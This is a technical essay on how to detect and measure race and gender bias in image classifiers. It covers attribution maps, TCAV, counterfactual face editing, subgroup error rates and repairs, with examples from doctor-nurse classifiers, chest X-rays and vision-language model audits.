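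A hijab is also an uneven proxy for gender, because nearly everyone who wears one is a woman but most women don't wear one. Since few pictures contain a hijab, a network could treat it as strong evidence for "nurse" and still have almost the same average scores for men and women. Comparing those averages would miss the harm to the small group of people who wear hijabs.

The short sleeves that the retrained doctor and nurse classifier used look like object evidence, since they are part of a uniform. They can still be correlated with gender. Suppose that 70% of nurses and 10% of doctors wear short sleeves, whatever their gender. In the search-engine pictures, where 78% of doctors were men and 93% of nurses were women, the shares would be

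$$\text{women: } \frac{0.7 \times 93 + 0.1 \times 22}{93 + 22} \approx 59\% \qquad \text{men: } \frac{0.7 \times 7 + 0.1 \times 78}{7 + 78} \approx 15\%$$

if the classes were the same size. Sleeves are then a fairly good guide to gender, but only because they are a guide to the job and the jobs are unbalanced. Among nurses alone, or doctors alone, they carry no information about gender, and a network that uses them treats a male nurse like a female one.

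If instead 80% of female nurses but only 40% of male nurses wore short sleeves, a classifier that relied on short sleeves would put male nurses at a disadvantage. Adding more male nurses to the training set would not necessarily remove that disadvantage. The attribution map would highlight the sleeves in both cases, so to tell them apart, someone has to count how many men and how many women in each job wear short sleeves.

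Skin tone appears on the face, neck, hands and arms, and it changes with the lighting. Credit spread over so many pixels can look fainter than the credit on a stethoscope, even when it adds up to more. With a complete attribution method, each region's total credit is therefore a better guide than its brightness on the map, but even the total can't distinguish an effect of skin tone from an effect of bare arms.

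### Race in X-rays

Radiologists have generally assumed that nobody can identify a patient's race from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to do it, using patients' self-reported race as the labels. They measured performance with the AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On chest X-rays from collections the networks had not trained on, the AUC for Asian, Black and White patients ranged from 0.91 to 0.98.

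To find where the networks got this information, Gichoya and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps. *Reading Race* (2021), the preprint of the study, reports that five radiologists examined the maps and found no region that was consistently responsible. When the researchers covered the highlighted areas with rectangles, the networks' AUC fell from about 0.94 on whole images but stayed at 0.67 or above.

That result could mean that the maps missed areas the networks used, or that the same information is present in many places. The rectangles themselves may also have caused some of the drop, and covering random areas of the same size would show how much.

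Further experiments in *Reading Race* support the idea that the information is spread widely. The researchers divided each X-ray into nine squares and trained new networks on images with one square removed. The AUC for recognising White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. Networks trained on a single square reached 0.87 or 0.88 with any of the top three, but only 0.60 with the one at the bottom centre. As in the max network, several parts were each nearly enough on their own and none was necessary. Because these were new networks, the figures show where information about race is available, which may not be where the original networks got it.

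Networks could also recognise race in severely degraded images. After Gichoya and colleagues filtered out the coarse structure, the radiologists on the team couldn't tell that the pictures were X-rays, but networks trained on such pictures still recognised race well. Even at a resolution of 4 by 4 pixels, the AUC was 0.63 to 0.66.

They then tested some possible explanations. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and a model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached 0.65. They concluded that the networks' ability to predict race was not due to proxies. This conclusion was too strong, because they had ruled out only a few recorded variables, and unrecorded ones could still act as proxies. A network trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases also reached an AUC of only 0.75, though such balancing can also lower performance by shrinking the training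 set.

Later work has found several likely contributors. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, investigated whether the information about race lies in the shades of grey rather than the anatomy. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, report that this work identified race from the number of pixels at each brightness.

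Shuffling an image's pixels would not change such a count. If a classifier used only the count, a map that satisfied the symmetry axiom and used a single-colour baseline would give equal credit to any two pixels of equal brightness. The map would look like a recoloured X-ray. It would be faithful, but a radiologist couldn't use it to find the organ responsible for the decision, because no particular organ would be responsible.

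The way hospitals take the images matters too. *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) links race recognition to the settings used to take the X-ray, and finds that correcting for them reduces underdiagnosis bias. Sutariya and Petersen name the patient's position relative to the machine as a major contributor. Position could be a proxy for how ill patients are, since those who can't stand often have their X-rays taken in bed.

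Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, showed that a race classifier can actually be classifying something else. Their networks recognised sex well from ultrasound videos of the heart, but recognised race poorly. They then changed the training data so that most White patients were male and most others were female. As the imbalance grew, the AUC for race rose from 0.57 towards 0.84, about the same as the AUC for sex. With age as the confounder, it approached 0.85. These results can't explain why networks recognise race much better in chest X-rays, but they show that a high AUC for race needn't reflect any visible sign of race.

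Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RadDiff*, used language and vision models to describe how X-rays that a network confidently classified as White differed from those it classified as Asian. The descriptions mostly concerned medical devices and procedures, such as the position of a catheter's tip. Shen and colleagues conclude that the network relied on devices and procedures rather than anatomy, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. The network may not have used the differences they found, some of the descriptions did concern anatomy, such as hernias and overinflated lungs, and the system's top answer was right only 47% of the time on its own benchmark.

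None of these studies establishes that a network trained to diagnose disease uses race. *Reading Race* reports freezing such a network and training a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation, which gave AUCs of 0.80 to 0.86. But a network can encode race without using it in the diagnosis. If an inner unit records race but has a weight of zero in the disease score, the new layer can still recover race perfectly from that unit.

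Sutariya and Petersen make the same distinction, and cite work by Glocker and colleagues in which diagnostic networks contained about as much information on race as a network trained only on ImageNet. However, MIT News (2024) describes a study in which the models that best predicted demographics also had the largest gaps in accuracy between groups. This correlation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the models use demographic shortcuts.

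*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which covers 117 chest X-ray models, traces group differences to the decision threshold that all groups share. If sick patients in one group tend to get lower scores, a single threshold will miss more of them. An attribution map can't show this because it explains the score, not the threshold. When Sztukiewicz and colleagues changed only the thresholds of their smile classifier, the attribution maps stayed the same.

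Removing the protected information is difficult. Sutariya and Petersen cropped X-rays to the lungs, which lowered the AUC for race from 0.62 to 0.59 on images from another hospital system but did not lower it on images from the original system. Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari (2026), in *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis*, trained a network to edit out signs of sex and age. After moderate editing, another network could still recognise sex with an AUC of about 0.80.

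### Does using a proxy count as using the attribute?

On a narrow view, a network that favours short hair uses hair and not gender, because it treats a short-haired woman like a short-haired man. The US Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *General Electric v. Gilbert* (1976). It held that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex, since non-pregnant people included women as well as men. Congress rejected this result in 1978 by defining pregnancy discrimination as sex discrimination.

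Britain's House of Lords took a broader view in *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990). The council let people of pension age swim free, which then meant women from 60 and men from 65. Mr James and his wife were both 61, but only he had to pay. The majority found direct sex discrimination, although the council's rule referred only to pension age.

A third approach is to examine effects. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against an employer's high-school diploma requirement, which excluded more Black applicants and had no demonstrated connection with doing the job, regardless of the employer's intentions. This is close to the distinction between object evidence and a shortcut, because a feature that disadvantages a group must be justified by the task itself, as a stethoscope is but a haircut isn't.

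The narrow view fails for image classifiers. No pixel is labelled "male", so a network can respond to gender only through visible features such as hair, jaws and clothes. If using those features never counted as using gender, no image classifier could use gender. But counting every correlated feature is too broad, since even stethoscopes are correlated with men when most doctors in the pictures are men.

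It seems more useful to ask whether the feature carries information about gender among people with the same job, and whether the network treats different signs of gender as interchangeable. If a square jaw, short hair and a necktie each raise the "doctor" score, and each matters less when the others are present, the network has probably learned something close to "looks male". If only the necktie raised the score, the evidence would be weaker, because the network might be responding to formal dress.

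### When a protected attribute is good evidence

Some tasks need protected attributes. Breast cancer is far rarer in men than in women, so the same faint shadow may deserve a different interpretation depending on the patient's sex. When the task is to estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray, the answer is a protected attribute. Radiologists also use separate standards for boys and girls in this task because girls' bones mature earlier. Gichoya and colleagues point out that medical researchers routinely account for age, sex and racial identity, while most deep learning research in medicine has ignored them.

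A network may need to use skin tone to treat patients equally. Inflammation looks different on dark and light skin, so a network that classifies rashes must compare a rash with the surrounding skin. Its score will depend on the combination of redness and skin tone, much as the "doctor" score depended on the combination of coat and gender, but here the combination can make the diagnosis more accurate for everyone.

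Race is more contentious, because it often stands in for something that doctors could measure directly. A widely used American formula from 2009 multiplied the estimate of kidney function by 1.159 for Black patients. This raised an estimate of 18 to 20.9, above the limit of 20, so the patient could not yet start building up time on the transplant waiting list. In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a formula without race. An average difference between groups, which defenders of the old formula could point to in the data, is a poor reason to delay a particular patient's transplant if a better measurement exists.

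Information correlated with race can also correct a bias. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (2021) describes networks that predict patients' pain from knee X-rays as a way to reduce unexplained racial disparities in pain. Deleting everything correlated with race could remove such signs of disease along with the shortcuts. Gichoya and colleagues also doubt that making networks "colorblind" would work in medical imaging, and recommend recording patients' race and checking how well a network performs for each group.

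The doctor and nurse classifier's use of gender has no comparable justification. Gender did predict the labels in the search results, so using it would raise accuracy on similar pictures. But gender isn't part of what makes someone a doctor or a nurse, and the errors fall on female doctors and male nurses. A coat, badge or stethoscope would be better evidence of their jobs than their gender is.

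## Testing whether a classifier uses race or gender

If attribution maps measured how much a classifier relies on gender, a more biased network would produce more maps that highlight faces and hair. *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations* tests this by controlling the bias of five AlexNets through their training data. Tong and Kagal varied the share of men among the doctors from 100% to 0%, and women made up the same share of the nurses in each training set. The table lists each network's accuracies and the share of its maps judged biased.

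| Men among doctors in training | Accuracy, male doctors | Accuracy, female doctors | Accuracy, male nurses | Accuracy, female nurses | Gap (points) | Maps judged biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 81.0% | 62.8% | 57.0% | 77.5% | 19.4 | 19% |
| 75% | 77.8% | 72.9% | 76.6% | 79.1% | 3.7 | 20% |
| 50% | 79.4% | 82.2% | 77.3% | 72.1% | 4.0 | 16% |
| 25% | 71.4% | 77.5% | 84.4% | 72.1% | 9.2 | 18% |
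| 0% | 66.7% | 86.0% | 85.9% | 53.5% | 25.9 | 19% |

The gap is the difference in accuracy between men and women in the same job, averaged over the two jobs. For the first network, it is (18.2 + 20.5) / 2 ≈ 19.4 points. The paper reports a gap of 2.0 for the balanced network, but the accuracies it reports for that network give 4.0 by the same formula, which fits the other four rows.

The gap varies about sevenfold across the networks, while the share of biased maps stays between 16% and 20%. The network with the smallest gap has the largest share. With 200 maps per network, each share has a standard error of almost three percentage points, so the differences between the shares could be due to chance. An engineer who found that a fifth of a network's maps highlighted faces or hair couldn't tell from that whether its gap was 4 points or 26.

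Tong and Kagal also tried a measure that follows the accuracy gap more closely. They took the maps they judged biased and compared how often the network was wrong about men and about women in the same job. The difference was 60 percentage points for the first network in the table, 11 for the balanced one and 39 for the last. But some of these error rates are based on only six maps, and the labels needed to calculate them are enough to calculate the accuracy gap directly, without any maps.

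The study's design limits how far its result generalizes. Tong and Kagal kept the convolutional layers fixed during fine-tuning, so Grad-CAM combined the same feature maps in all five networks, and only the weights on them differed. Grad-CAM's maps might shift more in a network whose filters also changed. The study also used AlexNet, which was already an old design in 2020. The paper reports no check on whether two people would judge the same maps alike.

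A second task suggests that a strong bias can hide a weaker one. Tong and Kagal trained a network to tell basketball players from volleyball players, using pictures in which the basketball players were mostly men and mostly wore red. Most of the maps highlighted the jersey and shorts. They correctly reflected the larger effect of jersey colour, but made it hard to estimate the effect of gender.

### Measuring where the attribution falls

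A program can replace the human judge if it has outlines, or masks, of the face, hair and clothing. Zhang, Bieri and Günther (2024), in *Biased Binary Attribute Classifiers Ignore the Majority Classes*, measure the share of a map that falls inside a mask. If $A_{ij}$ is the map's value at pixel $(i, j)$, and $B_{ij}$ is 1 inside the mask and 0 outside it, the share is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} B_{ij} A_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}$$

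Suppose the attribution map for "doctor" has a total of 6 on the face, 3 on the hair, 9 on the clothing and 2 on the background. The face and hair together have 9/20 = 45% of the attribution, and so does the clothing. But if the face and hair cover 6% of the picture and the clothing covers 45%, the attribution is 7.5 times as dense on the face and hair as on the clothing. Comparing two networks on the same pictures avoids this ambiguity, because the masks are the same for both. If the share on the face and hair falls from 45% to 20% after retraining, the size of the regions can't explain the change.

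Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 40 attributes of the faces in CelebA, once in the ordinary way and once with extra weight on the rarer answer for each attribute. They tested both versions on 10,458 pictures of people facing the camera. For heavy makeup, which 38% of the faces have, the weighted network missed fewer cases (6.5% instead of 11.3%) but raised more false alarms (8.1% instead of 4.6%). When the network answered "no heavy makeup", the share of attribution rose from 24% to 59% in the region where they expected the evidence to be. The maps and the error rates therefore changed together, although the imbalance was between "yes" and "no" answers and not between men and women.

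A low share of attribution inside the expected region doesn't always mean the network relies on another part of the person. For answers that were common in the training data, the ordinary network's maps were often blank or highlighted the corners of the picture. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network gave these answers by default, using a learned constant, and that the corners served the same purpose. A doctor and nurse classifier trained mostly on nurses could do the same, and the small share of attribution on the face would then be weak evidence about whether it uses gender.

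Even in the weighted network, less than half of the attribution for lipstick fell in the expected region. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may explain some of this, since a mouth is small. The network may also recognise lipstick partly by recognising women. In *Attention IoU*, Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025) test for this by comparing the map for one attribute with the map for CelebA's "Male" label.

They scale the two maps so that each sums to 1. If $P$ and $Q$ are the scaled maps, the score is

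$$\text{Attention-IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,Q_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}\left(\frac{P_{ij} + Q_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

which is 1 for identical maps and 0 for maps that don't overlap. Suppose the lipstick map lies half on the mouth and half on the eyes, and the "Male" map lies half on the eyes and half on the hair. Treating each region as one cell, the top is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the bottom is 0.25² + 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.375, so the score is 0.67. A score of 0.67 therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of the attribution overlaps.

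Across CelebA's other attributes, the scores ranged from 0.63 for black hair to 0.94 for lipstick. The lipstick maps highlighted the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth, much as the "Male" maps did. The network's outputs for the two attributes were strongly negatively correlated (−0.88). The network therefore probably uses signs of gender to detect lipstick.

Eyeglasses scored 0.86 although they correlate only weakly with the "Male" label. Serianni and colleagues suspected a false alarm, because evidence of glasses and evidence of gender both lie around the eyes. They trained separate networks on people with and without glasses. When everyone wore glasses, the "Male" maps moved from the eyes to the mouth, which suggests that the original network had used different features in the same place. They acknowledge that their score can't detect this by itself, since a map shows location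 but not shape, colour or texture.

Serianni and colleagues first checked the method on Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. When they made the background a better predictor of the type of bird in the training images, the overlap between the maps and the bird fell from 0.72 to 0.42. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the classifier handled worst fell from 81% to 21%. They write that the two decreases are almost exactly proportional, but overlap fell by 42% and accuracy by 74%, so the change in overlap showed that the harm had increased but not by how much.

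### Concept directions

TCAV, the method that tests a concept defined by example pictures, doesn't depend on location. For gender, the concept is the direction $v$ in an inner layer that separates pictures of men from pictures of women. If $h(x)$ is the layer's output for picture $x$, the effect on the score of class $c$ of moving slightly in that direction is

$$D_c(x) = \nabla_h S_c\bigl(h(x)\bigr) \cdot v$$

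The TCAV score is the share of the class's pictures for which $D_c(x)$ is positive. If a move towards "men" would raise the "doctor" score in 90 of 100 pictures of doctors, the TCAV score is 90%.

Tong and Kagal applied TCAV to their five networks and compared the scores for "men" and "women". The difference was 6.5 percentage points for the balanced network and between 32.5 and 44 for the other four. TCAV therefore separated the balanced network from the rest far better than the maps did. But the network with an accuracy gap of 3.7 points had a larger TCAV difference (37.5) than the one with a gap of 25.9 (34.5).

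TCAV is insensitive to degree because it counts the signs of the changes in score and ignores their sizes. If a move towards "men" raises every doctor's score by 0.001, TCAV gives 100%. If, in another network, the move raises 60% of the scores by 5 and lowers the rest slightly, TCAV gives 60%, even though gender affects the second network's scores far more.

The published TCAV scores are also puzzling. Tong and Kagal say they used the opposite gender as the negative examples for each concept, which should make the "men" and "women" directions roughly opposite. If moving in one direction raised the classifier's score, moving in the other would then lower it, and the two TCAV scores would sum to about 100%. In the paper they sum to between 149% and 174%. The procedure may have differed from the description, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

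The choice of example pictures also matters. Tong and Kagal first used a collection of portraits, which worked poorly because the pictures of doctors and nurses showed more of the body. They replaced the portraits with 100 pictures per concept from an image search, most of which showed white people. The resulting gender directions also partly measured race, which raised the scores for volleyball but not for basketball.

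### Changing the person in the picture

A counterfactual test changes the person's apparent race or gender in the picture, leaves the coat and stethoscope alone, and measures the change in the class score. This comes closest to testing whether the network would have scored the same doctor differently if she had looked like a man, but the altered picture is hard to produce.

*Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) uses a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a realistic face. People first rate a large sample of generated faces for gender, skin tone, hair length and other attributes. The researchers then use a linear model to find how to change the numbers to alter one attribute. Because a change towards "female" may also lengthen the hair, they adjust these changes to separate the attributes. They build grids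 of faces in which, for example, skin tone changes along the rows and hair length along the columns. People then rate the finished faces to measure what actually changed.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the grids to re-examine a well-known finding that three commercial gender classifiers made the most errors on dark-skinned women in portraits of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia. They found the same pattern with two classifiers of their own on similar portraits. On the generated faces, however, they found effects of gender, hair length, age and facial hair, but not of skin colour. Almost no light-skinned women in the portraits had short hair, so an effect of hair length could look like an effect of skin colour.

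The original finding still holds, because the systems did fail more often on dark-skinned women in those portraits. But this result suggests a different cause, so fixing the failures might take more pictures of women with short hair as well as more of dark-skinned women. The result depends on the generator, which had learned mostly from pictures of white people. All four researchers had ties to Amazon Web Services, which sells face analysis software, so an independent replication would be useful.

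The human ratings are expensive. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (2023) applied a similar approach to programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person, and needed 555,000 human annotations for 48,000 pairs of generated faces.

Editing real photographs keeps the clothes and surroundings realistic. For *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) took eight photographs for each of six occupations, including doctor and nurse. They had an image generator edit each face into ten versions, one for each combination of five racial groups and two genders. They checked the 480 results and found the intended race and gender in 97.9% of them.

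Even with instructions to change only the face, some edits altered the hair, neckline, expression or apparent age. The instructions allowed small changes to hairstyle where the face would otherwise look implausible. *Mitigating Bias Using Model-Agnostic Data Attribution* (De Coninck, Leroux and Simoens, 2024) cites a less expected effect from work by Denton and colleagues, in which changing heavy makeup also changed hairstyle or hair colour.

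A grid shows why this matters. Suppose a network gives these "doctor" scores to four versions of one photograph, all with the same white coat:

| | Short hair | Long hair |
|---|---|---|
| Male face | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Female face | 2.6 | 1.0 |

Changing the face alone lowers the score by 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the hair. Changing the hair alone lowers it by 1.4 or 1.6. Changing both lowers it by 2.0, so a tester who thought only the face had changed would overestimate the face's effect at least threefold.

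The 2.0 is still a reasonable answer to a broader question about perceived gender, since a test of that should include hair if the network uses hair to distinguish men from women. Changes to clothing are a more serious problem because they alter evidence about objects as well as gender. If the editor turned the white coat into a blouse, the fall in score could be a proper response to the missing coat.

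Editing may also leave traces that affect the score. As a control, the same program can turn a man into a different man. If that lowers the "doctor" score by 0.1 on average and turning him into a woman lowers it by 0.9, editing itself can explain only a small part of the 0.9 drop.

### Counting errors by subgroup

Comparing error rates requires only test photographs labelled with job and perceived gender, not maps or edited pictures. The comparison has to be made separately for each job. Tong and Kagal's first network, which never saw a female doctor or a male nurse in training, was right about 69% of the men and 70% of the women in their test. The 19-point gap between men and women in the same job doesn't appear in these overall figures because the network was more accurate for male doctors and female nurses, and the two advantages almost cancelled out.

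The test set also needs enough people in each subgroup. If a classifier is about 80% accurate, each subgroup needs around 770 photographs to bring the 95% margin of error on the accuracy gap between two subgroups down to four points. Few collections have that many, and dividing people by race and age as well makes the subgroups even smaller.

A gap in error rates shows which group the network misclassifies more often, but not why, as the portraits of parliamentarians illustrated. Equal error rates don't rule out the use of gender either. If a network gives every male doctor a score of 5 and every female doctor a score of 2, and the threshold for "doctor" is 0, it classifies all of them correctly. The difference in scores would become harmful if someone used them to rank applicants or raised the threshold to 3. Recording the average score for each subgroup would reveal the difference.

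### Repairs that move the maps, the errors or both

In the original doctor and nurse experiment, balanced training data improved accuracy and moved the highlighted regions in the example maps from faces to clothing. Tong and Kagal's balanced network had a much smaller accuracy gap than their most biased ones, but the share of biased maps fell by only three percentage points, so someone looking only at the maps would have concluded that balancing the data had hardly worked.

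Balancing can also fail to repair the errors. *Women also Snowboard* (Burns, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) studied networks that caption photographs and often call a woman a man if she is, for example, on a snowboard. The goal here is the reverse of that for doctors and nurses, because a caption's gender word should depend on the person's appearance, not the surroundings. Training on equal numbers of women and men left the share of wrong gender words at about 12.8%. Burns and colleagues suggest that the training data remained unbalanced for particular objects, such as umbrellas.

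Their own repair, called Equalizer, adds two penalties to training. For the confusion loss, they cover the person in a training picture and compare the probabilities of "woman" and "man" on the covered picture $I'$:

$$C = \bigl|\,p(\text{woman} \mid I') - p(\text{man} \mid I')\,\bigr|$$

If the network gives "man" a probability of 0.6 and "woman" 0.2 when nobody is visible, the penalty is 0.4. The confidence loss applies to the whole picture. For a photograph of a woman, it is roughly the probability of "man" divided by that of "woman". It is therefore low when "woman" is much more probable than "man", even if a neutral word such as "person" also has a high probability.

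A workshop version of *Women also Snowboard* (Hendricks, Burns and colleagues, 2018) reports errors and maps side by side for 500 pictures of men and 500 of women. The last column gives the share of Grad-CAM maps whose brightest point lay on a person.

| Training | Wrong gender word | Brightest point on a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.3% | 40.7% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 20.4% | 37.4% |
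| Extra weight on gender words | 15.7% | 46.0% |
| Confusion loss only | 16.5% | 40.5% |
| Confidence loss only | 10.6% | 46.8% |
| Both losses (Equalizer) | 8.1% | 48.7% |

Equalizer improved both measures, but its confusion loss alone lowered the errors by almost four points without improving the maps. Even with the full Equalizer, the brightest point fell on a person in fewer than half of the maps.

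In the longer paper, captions that called a woman a man fell from 34.1% to 13.0%, while the opposite mistake rose slightly, from 4.2% to 4.6%. Part of the improvement came from using neutral words more often for both groups, and correct gender words for men fell from 75% to 59%. When Burns and colleagues covered the people in the test pictures, Equalizer still used roughly two male words for every female one. It therefore relied less on the surroundings than before but still used them, which the error rates alone would not have shown.

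For doctors and nurses, one could reverse the confusion loss by covering the coat, stethoscope and other clothing during training, leaving the face and hair visible, and penalising any difference between the probabilities of "doctor" and "nurse". This would directly discourage the network from deciding by face or hair. It might not discourage a rule like the earlier one in which a coat counts only for men, because that rule gives everyone the same score when the coat is hidden. Checking for that rule would require a counterfactual test on uncovered pictures.

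De Coninck and colleagues change the training pictures instead of the loss. They train a small network to predict an unwanted attribute, such as blond hair, from one patch of a picture at a time. Patches where it predicts confidently contain information about that attribute, whether or not any particular classifier uses it. They then add noise to those patches and train the real classifier on the result. They tested this on a gender classifier whose training pictures showed two-thirds of the women and none of the men as blond, and they report that the noise helped. For doctors and nurses, the noise would cover much of the face and hair, but this would do little harm because the evidence for the job is elsewhere in the picture.

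Balancing a dataset by race can be incomplete in the same way. Burns and colleagues cite a study in which Black and white people appeared about equally often in pictures of basketball, yet networks used the presence of a Black person as evidence for "basketball". This was probably because white people far outnumbered Black people in the other pictures. If half of the people in basketball pictures are Black but only 10% of those in other pictures are, seeing a Black person multiplies the odds of "basketball" by five. The racial mix needs to match across classes, and equal numbers within one class don't ensure that.

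Training on broader data seems to have made chest X-ray classifiers fairer. Solomon and colleagues describe work by Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues, who found that networks detected disease at different rates depending on patients' sex, age and race. Training on a mixture of three X-ray collections halved those gaps. Solomon and colleagues' own method edits signs of sex and age out of the images. It kept the diagnostic AUC within five points of its value on unedited images, but its AUC for the worst-served subgroup was only about 0.70.

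### Audits of vision-language models

Some vision-language models, of which CLIP is the best known, place pictures and phrases in a shared space, where a short distance means a good match. In *Surgeons Are Indian Males and Speech Therapists Are White Females*, Siddiqui, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used four such models to search FairFace, a collection of faces balanced by race, for the 100 pictures that best matched each of 33 healthcare job names. For "nurse", between 1% and 10% of the faces were male, depending on the model. For "cardiologist", 93% were male in two of the models. The results for "surgeon" varied more, and in one model the faces were almost evenly divided between male and female.

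These figures show which faces a model associates with a job when it has no better evidence, but not whether a stethoscope or a name badge would override the association. Taking only the top 100 also magnifies small differences. Suppose a model searches 100,000 faces, half of them male, and women match "nurse" better than men by half a standard deviation on average. If the match scores follow bell curves, only about 15 of the top 100 faces will be male.

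*Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (Konavoor, Dandekar and colleagues, 2025) compares 220 photographs of faces with 150 statements about work and other activities. As a control, it repeats the calculation with shuffled gender labels to show how strong the associations would look by chance.

Chen and colleagues used their edited photographs to test models that answer questions, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The clothes and background stayed nearly the same across the ten versions of each person, so differences in the answers are more likely to be due to the face. All four models with usable answers gave higher salary estimates for men than for women when shown a picture and told the person's occupation. GPT-5 had the largest gap.

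Chen and colleagues also compared Gemini's salary estimates for their edited photographs with its estimates for ordinary ones. They measured how far the estimates for each gender departed from the overall pattern. On the paper's scale, the departure was 7.5 for women and 11.7 for men with ordinary photographs, and 4.2 for women and 4.7 for men with edited ones. Clothing and surroundings may therefore account for much of the apparent gender gap in ordinary photographs, although the two collections also show different people.

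The size of the bias depended heavily on the form of the question. In another test, Chen and colleagues showed the models two versions of the same photograph and had them choose who appeared to earn more. They presented each pair in both orders and discarded inconsistent answers and refusals, about 19% of the total. For 79% of the pairings of racial and gender groups, Gemini chose the same group nearly every time. A forced choice turns even a slight preference into a consistent win, so this test measures the direction of a bias better than its size. The direction also changed with the question. The models tended to choose men as the higher earners and women as safer to approach.
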